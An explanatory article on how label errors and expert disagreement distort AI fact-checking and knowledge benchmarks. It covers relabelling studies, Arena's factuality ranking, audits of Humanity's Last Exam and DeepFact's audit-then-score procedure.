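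GPT-4 and PaLM 2, the two flagging models, rose furthest in the AUROC ranking. Bias towards them can't explain most of their gain, because models that had no part in the flagging improved too. The accuracy figures imply that GPT-4's answers matched the experts' on about 74 of the 84 changed labels, and GPT-4o's on about 71. GPT-4o comes from the same company and may make the same errors as GPT-4, so Mistral 7B v0.3 is a better test. Its answers matched on about 61, where random guessing would match on 42. Most of the corrections are probably sound, but GPT-4's role in the flagging could account for its small AUROC lead over GPT-4o.

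Seo and colleagues left their four flagging models out of the ranking to avoid this bias, but the ranking still includes related models. OpenAI made both o1 and two of the flagging models, and MiniCheck was trained partly on examples written by a third, Llama 3.1 405B. The experts in the other study saw no model output, whereas Seo and colleagues' annotators read a model's argument before deciding, and a persuasive argument may have led them to accept some wrong corrections.

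Missed errors are still unlikely to undo o1's lead of about 67 items over MiniCheck. If o1's answers matched every wrong label that the recheck missed, and MiniCheck's matched 80% of them, correcting one such label would lower o1's score by one item and MiniCheck's by 0.6 items on average. Closing the gap would take about 167 missed errors, or 12% of the unchecked items, and the recheck found only 117 errors in the whole dataset.

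The way items were selected for GrayFacts explains its strange scores. An item could enter only if a strong model had disagreed with its label, so other strong models were likely to disagree with it too. A weak model's answers are less like theirs, so its score is closer to chance. Seo and colleagues find it unintuitive that Llama 3.1 8B beats o1, and they attribute the scores to benchmarks that label ambiguous cases differently. But random guessing would score at least 40, and inconsistent labels alone wouldn't push a model down to 9.

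Models are known to prefer their own work, though people can also favour or distrust a model's judgement. Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, found in 2026 that model judges chose their own responses 70% more often than people chose them. Arena measured preferences rather than labels, and a final human decision should limit the effect on relabelling. The simplest safeguard would be for people to also check a random sample of the undisputed labels. If they found no errors in a sample of 100, the error rate among the undisputed labels would probably be below 3%.

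### Ways to record a disagreement

Suppose three annotators label "Shakira is Canadian". One chooses "refuted", and two choose "not enough info". The final label, and the credit for a model that answers "refuted", depend on how the benchmark combines their choices:

| Method | Final label | Credit for "refuted" |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | not enough info | 0 |
| Removal of disputed items | none | not scored |
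| Extra label | disputed | 0, or not scored |
| Share of annotators | refuted 1/3, not enough info 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Evidence takes precedence | refuted | 1 |

Majority voting is simple, but it fails when only one person notices a subtle error, as often happened between the two experts in the TRUE study. Removing disputed items makes comparisons between models cleaner, though the score then describes only the easier part of the task. Giving these items their own label records the disagreement, but many benchmarks leave them out of their scores, which has the same effect as removing them. Reporting the share of annotators who chose each label preserves the most information. With three annotators, however, the only possible shares are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so one careless person makes a clear claim look disputed.

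*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule in the last row. Its benchmark has 1,913 claims from language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Three professional annotators judged each claim against up to ten web pages from approved sites. A "supported" or "refuted" label overrides "not enough info" because it comes with a quoted passage. If "supported" and "refuted" conflict, the majority decides. Two more labels, one for opinions and other unverifiable statements and one for unreadable claims, each count only if all three annotators choose it.

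This rule suits a task in which people often overlook evidence. If each annotator has a 70% chance of finding the decisive passage, at least one of the three will find it 97% of the time, while a majority will find it only 78% of the time. But the rule also magnifies overinterpretation. If each annotator has a 5% chance of reading too much into an inconclusive page, 14% of the unsettled claims will get a firm label, compared with 0.7% under majority voting. (Both calculations assume that the annotators' errors are independent.)

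The rule settled 98% of the labels automatically, which doesn't mean that the annotators agreed on 98%. As a check, two more people relabelled 50 claims, and both matched the final label on 94% of them. But they were given the passages that the first annotators had used, so this tests how people read the evidence and gives little indication of whether they would have found it.

If a claim says that something has not happened, such as that Japan's weather agency has not announced an early heatwave, the benchmark's annotators label it supported when none of the pages mentions the event. FEVER's annotators wouldn't treat the lack of a mention as evidence.

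### The same labels with different evidence

A label also depends on what the annotators could see, which may differ from what the model sees. Niwa and colleagues left out the unverifiable claims and tested six models on the remaining 1,738, changing only the material in the prompt. These are three models' macro F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the prompt also gave the date on which the label held:

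| Material in addition to the claim and date | LLM-jp-4 | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.474 | 0.557 | 0.593 |
| Quoted passage | 0.741 | 0.776 | 0.761 |
| Quoted passage, question and full answer | 0.370 | 0.714 | 0.750 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.618 | 0.705 | 0.707 |
| Extracts, question and full answer | 0.389 | 0.690 | 0.691 |

GPT-5.1 leads when the prompt contains only the quoted passage, and Sonnet 5 leads when it also contains the question and answer. LLM-jp-4, a small open model, nearly matches both when given only the passage but falls far behind when the question and answer are added. It then labelled 93% of the claims as supported, up from 54%, apparently because it treated the answer as evidence for the claims made in that answer. The last row is closest to what the annotators saw, but a benchmark that published only the second row would make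 the three models look about equally good.

### Arena's truth probabilities

Arena uses probabilities instead of fixed labels in the factuality ranking it introduced in 2026. Its usual ranking is based on users' votes for the better of two models' responses to the same request. For the factuality ranking, software extracts the claims in models' responses that can be checked on the web, and search agents estimate the probability that each is true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of verified claims, so that about 70% of the claims rated 0.7 should be true. It has rated more than two million claims.

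Let a and b be the average truth probabilities of the claims in the two responses. The first response then receives this share of a win:

1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b) / T)).

Arena sets the constant T so that these results vary about as much as human votes do. If T were 0.1, an average of 0.95 against 0.85 would count as 73% of a win. Arena then finds the ratings that best fit the human votes and the factuality results together, giving factuality a weight of 25%.

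These probabilities express uncertainty about whether a claim is true, not the share of people who chose a label. A rating of 0.6 might mean the evidence is thin, or that the claim is true on one reading and false on another, and the average treats both cases alike. The average also gives every claim equal weight. In the Japanese benchmark, only a quarter of the claims answered the question directly, and all six models were worse at checking those than the rest.

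If only one response makes checkable claims, the result is a tie when those claims are mostly true and a loss for that response when they are mostly false. A model that never states a checkable fact therefore can't lose on factuality. Arena relies on the human votes to lower such a model's ranking, which is one reason to keep the factuality weight well below 100%. Another reason, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), is that the fact-checking is "very pedantic" and may not match what people find useful.

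As the weight increases, OpenAI and Grok models rise or stay level, Anthropic and Google models fall or stay level, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 drop sharply. As of July 2026, users could not change the weight, but Arena has published how the scores change across the full range of weights, so readers can see which rankings depend on the 25% weight.

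## Expert disagreement in Humanity's Last Exam and research reports

Few people can check a claim about soil bacteria or condensed matter physics, and those who can need much longer than someone checking whether a Wikipedia page calls Shakira Colombian, which anyone who reads English can do. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) prepared a benchmark of claims from research reports for *DeepFact* and found that checking one hard claim could take hours. People were slower and less accurate when a claim was even slightly outside their field. Adding a second labeller often didn't help, because people from a neighbouring field tended to defer to the first, which raises agreement without making the labels more accurate.

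Specialist sources also conflict, sometimes because they address slightly different questions. SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, includes the claim that ADHD medication does not increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. It labels the claim as supported, based on a study that found no increase. A later study with longer follow-up found a modest increase in cardiovascular disease, a broader category. Whether the later study refutes the claim depends on what counts as a serious event, so someone has to define that term before labelling the claim.

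### What Humanity's Last Exam measures

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 questions written by nearly 1,000 academics and other specialists. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Mathematics makes up 41% of the questions, biology and medicine 11%, computer science 10%, physics 9% and chemistry 7%. The questions are short-answer or multiple-choice, and a prompted language model grades the responses.

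HLE tests both knowledge and reasoning. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, which a model is unlikely to get right unless it has learned the anatomy. Another describes a random process on a graph and asks for which kinds of graph the process settles into a uniform distribution. A model can work out that answer by reasoning. A low score can therefore come from missing knowledge or poor reasoning, and gold answers can be wrong for either reason.

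Like SimpleQA's, HLE's selection process favoured faulty questions, because a question went to review only if leading models failed it. About 13,000 questions passed this filter. People with graduate degrees then reviewed them, but did not have to check a whole worked solution if that would take more than five minutes, according to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the preprint that introduced the benchmark.

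### The first audits

In July 2025, the research organization FutureHouse checked HLE's biology and chemistry questions using human reviewers and AI analysis. It judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading based on published research, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

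Phan and colleagues responded with their own figures for expert disagreement. They put the rate at 15.4% for the whole benchmark and about 18% for biology, chemistry and health, or 25% if one dissenting expert makes a question count as disputed. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the benchmark that they would keep updating.

The rule for combining experts' opinions could therefore explain much of the gap between 18% and 29%. The samples also differ, since FutureHouse's did not include health as a separate subject. Both figures measure disagreement rather than error, because an expert can dispute a correct answer and several experts can accept a wrong one.

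### HLE-Verified

In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues published *HLE-Verified*, a revision of the benchmark for which they checked all 2,500 questions. In the first stage, outside specialists separately judged each question's problem, answer and rationale (the worked explanation stored with the answer). Several language models also answered each question eight times, to find cases where their answers consistently differed from the gold answer. The team's own experts then confirmed 668 questions (27%) without changes.

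In the second stage, two independent groups of specialists proposed repairs to questions that looked fixable, and language models generated more. The team's experts chose or combined the proposals but were not allowed to change what a question was meant to test. This produced 1,143 revised questions (46%). The team marked the remaining 689 (28%) as uncertain and noted why and what expertise was needed to settle them.

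The separate verdicts show which part was at fault in the 1,832 questions that did not pass the first stage:

| Subject | Problem valid | Answer valid | Rationale invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | over 92% | 59.6% | 65.9% |
| Biology and medicine | over 92% | 58.6% | 66.4% |
| Chemistry | 73.3% | 67.3% | 70.3% |
| Physics | 30.0% | under 30% | 10.9% |

The reviewers marked most of the other physics questions uncertain, so the low figures for physics do not mean that most of its questions are faulty. The verdicts partly reflect the team's expertise in each subject.

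Some corrections are straightforward. One question described a patient with a complete palsy of the nerve that controls most eye movements, and the gold answer placed the damage in the reticular formation. The corrected answer is the midbrain, which contains that nerve's nucleus.

Some answers depend on how an expert reads the question. In speculative decoding, a small language model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each token. One question asked for the expected acceptance rate if the same model does both jobs. The original answer was less than 1, because two ways of running the calculation on a graphics chip give slightly different numbers. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 1, which is correct for the algorithm in theory. An engineer could still reasonably defend the original answer.

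A wrong rationale does not affect a model's score, because graders use only the problem and the answer. The 46% is therefore not the share of questions that were scored wrongly. That share can be estimated from the published results, which cover only the questions without images. If changes to problems and answers affected a share q of these questions, then

overall gain in accuracy = q × gain on the changed questions.

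Gemini 3 Pro gained 7.78 points overall and 29.94 points on the changed questions, so q is 0.26. Four of the other six models in the results also give 0.26, and the remaining two give 0.24 and 0.29. The estimates for HLE so far are:

| Source | Questions | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | biology and chemistry | wrong or misleading answer | about 29% |
| Phan and colleagues | all | expert disagreement | 15.4% |
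| Phan and colleagues | biology, chemistry and health | expert disagreement | about 18% |
| Zhai and colleagues | all | any part revised, including the rationale | 46% |
| Calculated from their scores | all without images | problem or answer revised | about 26% |

The last figure does not include faults among the uncertain questions, so the full share of faulty problems and answers is probably higher.

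### Accuracy and calibration after the revision

These are the results for five models on the questions without images. "Changed questions" are those with a revised problem or answer.

| Model | Accuracy, all questions | Accuracy, changed questions | Calibration error, changed questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% | 74 → 45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% | 59 → 27 |
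| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% | 63 → 28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% | 70 → 28 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% → 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% | 83 → 47 |

The revision left the order of the models unchanged, although Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 7.1 points to 4.9.

Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from its accuracy. A model is well calibrated at 50% confidence if about half of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. A model that is 90% confident in a right answer looks badly overconfident if the gold answer is wrong, so part of the overconfidence that HLE recorded came from wrong gold answers. Over all the questions, the revision lowered GPT-5.2's calibration error from 45 to 36. An error of 36 is still high, so wrong gold answers explain only part of the original error.

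The changed questions were also easier than the rest. If they make up 26% of the total, Grok scored about 43% on them and 24% on the other questions, while DeepSeek scored about 47% and 31%. One likely reason is that HLE's original filter let in easy questions if their gold answers were wrong. Another is that the other questions include the uncertain ones, some of which must still have wrong answers.

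Another possible explanation is that language models helped with the repairs. The model that proposed corrections had access to earlier models' responses, so a mistake shared by many models could have become the new gold answer. Experts made the final decisions, which limits this risk. A better check would be to have specialists repair a sample of the questions without seeing any model output, then compare their answers with the model-assisted ones.

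### Who was wrong in physics

Physicists could settle many of the questions that were uncertain in *HLE-Verified*. In September 2026, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, reported an expert check of six physics benchmarks, including HLE's 202 physics questions without images. GPT-5.6 Sol had up to five attempts at each HLE question, and the grader rejected every attempt on 98 of them. Physics PhD students then decided what had gone wrong:

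- A *benchmark error* means that the problem or its gold answer was faulty (86 questions).
- A *grader error* means that the grader rejected a correct response (4 questions).
- A *model error* means that the model was wrong on a sound question (8 questions).

At least 43% of the 202 questions were therefore faulty. The true share could be higher, because nobody reviewed the 104 questions that the model had passed.

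Across all six benchmarks, 63% of the errors were benchmark errors, 31% were grader errors and 6% were model errors. These shares combine two kinds of audit. On two of the benchmarks, experts reviewed questions whether or not the model had failed them, and they had no record of the original grades, so they could not count grader errors. On the other four, reviewers saw only rejected responses, and the shares were 57% benchmark errors, 38% grader errors and 5% model errors.

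Many of the grader errors resembled those caused by missing aliases, in that the grader rejected a correct answer written in a different mathematical form. One rule-based grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) as the tension in a rope because the gold answer was written as (√6/18)P, which is the same quantity.

Most of these questions require a derivation, so the study is better evidence about reasoning than about factual recall. A reader with little specialist knowledge can still spot some of the wrong answers. One HLE question asks for (1 − cos a)/(1 − cos b), where a and b are angles between stars. The gold answer was −√2, which is impossible because neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative. The correct answer is 2 − √2.

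After Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions from HLE's physics set, GPT-5.6 Sol's average accuracy rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing questions the model had failed is enough to explain the increase. Its original score corresponds to about 96 correct answers out of 202, which would be 83% of the 116 remaining questions. The removals may also favour GPT-5.6 Sol over other models, since its failures determined which questions the experts reviewed. Its lead over Claude Fable 5 grew from 0.3 to 3.0 points.

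The physicists often disagreed too. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 rejected responses from the four benchmarks, and they chose different labels for 56 (29%). A third reviewer settled these cases. On HLE, in 13 of the 84 pairs of reviewers, one blamed the question and the other blamed the model. Even if the model was at fault in all 13, at least 73 of the 98 failures were benchmark errors.

### Hidden claims in research reports

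AI-written research reports are even harder to check than exam questions, because a report can contain hundreds of claims that draw on many papers. For *DeepFact*, Huang and colleagues recruited PhD students who had each published as first author in the field they would check. Each student wrote six research questions, and AI systems searched the web and wrote a report on each. The student then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking.

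To measure the specialists' accuracy, the team hid 143 claims with known answers among the 621 in the test set. They made 120 of these false by altering sentences in the reports. For example, they changed one antibiotic resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300 in one sentence, and swapped the papers credited with two findings in another. The other 23 were narrow claims the team had checked against the cited source. The specialists knew there were hidden tests and had to pass them to get full pay.

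Specialists working without AI help labelled 87 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, or 60.8%. This figure is better read as a measure of how often they notice an error than of how accurately they label ordinary claims, because 84% of the hidden claims were false. In the rest of the test set, specialists eventually judged only 27% of claims to be unsupported. Someone who rejected every hidden claim would have scored 84%. The specialists caught 64 of the 120 false claims (53%) if they labelled all 23 true claims correctly, and 87 (73%) if they labelled all 23 wrongly.

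ExpertQA, an older dataset of specialist answers, seems to have similar problems. The team's fact-checking system, DeepFact-Eval, disagreed with ExpertQA's labels on 90 of 200 sentences. The team set aside 14 that made no checkable claim and gave 30 of the remaining 76 to experts, who saw neither the original label nor the system's verdict. The experts sided with the system on 28. If that rate holds for all 76, about 35% of the 200 labels are wrong. However, the experts could use language models in their research, so they may have repeated some of the system's mistakes.

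### Audit-then-score

To improve the labels, Huang and colleagues let the systems under test challenge them. Their procedure, audit-then-score, works as follows:

1. Specialists label each claim as supported, inconclusive or contradicted and write down their reasons. These labels are the first version of the benchmark.
2. A fact-checking system, the challenger, checks every claim.
3. Where it disagrees with the current label, it submits its own verdict with evidence.
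4. An auditor compares the two arguments and changes the label if the challenger's is stronger.
5. The accepted changes make up a new version of the benchmark, and the challenger gets its score on that version.

In the experiment, the original specialists acted as auditors for three rounds, with a stronger challenger each time. They did not know how strong each challenger was.

| Round | Challenger | Accuracy on hidden claims | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time |
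|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 60.8% | 621 | 65.5% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 80.4% | 361 | 21.1% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 85.3% | 247 | 7.7% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 90.9% | 182 | 5.7% |

By the end, the specialists had labelled 130 of the 143 hidden claims correctly, so they had caught at least 107 of the 120 false ones. The three audit rounds took about half as much expert time as the original labelling.

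In the first audit round, the challenger was right on 73% of the hidden claims. The specialists reached 80%, better than either had done alone, so they did not simply copy the challenger. They corrected 32 of the 40 labels that they had got wrong and the challenger had got right. Some of that gain may have come from looking at the claims a second time. A control group that rechecked its labels without a challenger would show how much.

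The procedure is much weaker when the specialist and the challenger make the same mistake, because nothing prompts an audit when a challenger agrees with a wrong label. The specialist and the first challenger were both wrong on 16 hidden claims, and that round corrected none of them. The rechecks of crowd-annotated fact-verification data had the same limitation.

### When the tested systems help set the labels

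A challenger can also persuade an auditor to accept a wrong label. In the first audit round, the specialist was right and the challenger wrong on 23 hidden claims, and the specialist switched to the wrong label on 4 of them. Over many rounds, such switches could make the labels drift towards the challengers' habits, and the challengers would then score better without being more accurate.

DeepFact-Eval is the obvious system to check because it was the challenger in two of the three rounds and also leads the finished benchmark. With GPT-4.1, it scored 83.4%. The best competing system, GPT-Researcher, was never a challenger and scored 69.1% with the same model. If DeepFact-Eval was wrong on a fifth of the claims and persuaded the specialists as often as the first challenger did, it would have gained about 3.5 points, much less than its 14-point lead. A stronger system might argue for its mistakes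 more convincingly, but no other system beat DeepFact-Eval on the hidden claims either, and those answers did not come from any challenger.

The risk will be greater in future versions, because Huang and colleagues plan to let AI systems do most of the auditing. They would bring experts back for a new audit once updates have changed more than 5% of the labels, or about 31 of the 621 claims. They would also keep using the hidden claims to detect a decline in quality. The hidden set is good for detecting missed errors, but it has only 23 true claims, too few to reliably show when an auditor rejects too many true claims. Adding more true claims would help with this.

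The team tested a rule that a label changes only if a human and an AI auditor both agree, with mixed results. Accuracy on the hidden claims rose from about 86% to 88% in the second round, but fell from 90.9% to 90.2% in the third because the rule also blocked some good corrections.

Revising the labels is still better than keeping a fixed set in which specialists missed at least a quarter of the planted errors, but scores from different versions are not comparable. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 36.4% on the revised HLE and GPT-5.2 scored 33.4% on the original, which could wrongly suggest that DeepSeek is ahead. GPT-5.2 leads by at least 6.9 points when both models are scored on the same version.

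Huang and colleagues therefore recommend stating the benchmark version with every score, publishing a list of changes and rescoring old responses when the labels change. Rescoring is easy for DeepFact's benchmark, where only the labels change. *HLE-Verified* also changed the wording of some questions, so models have to answer those again.
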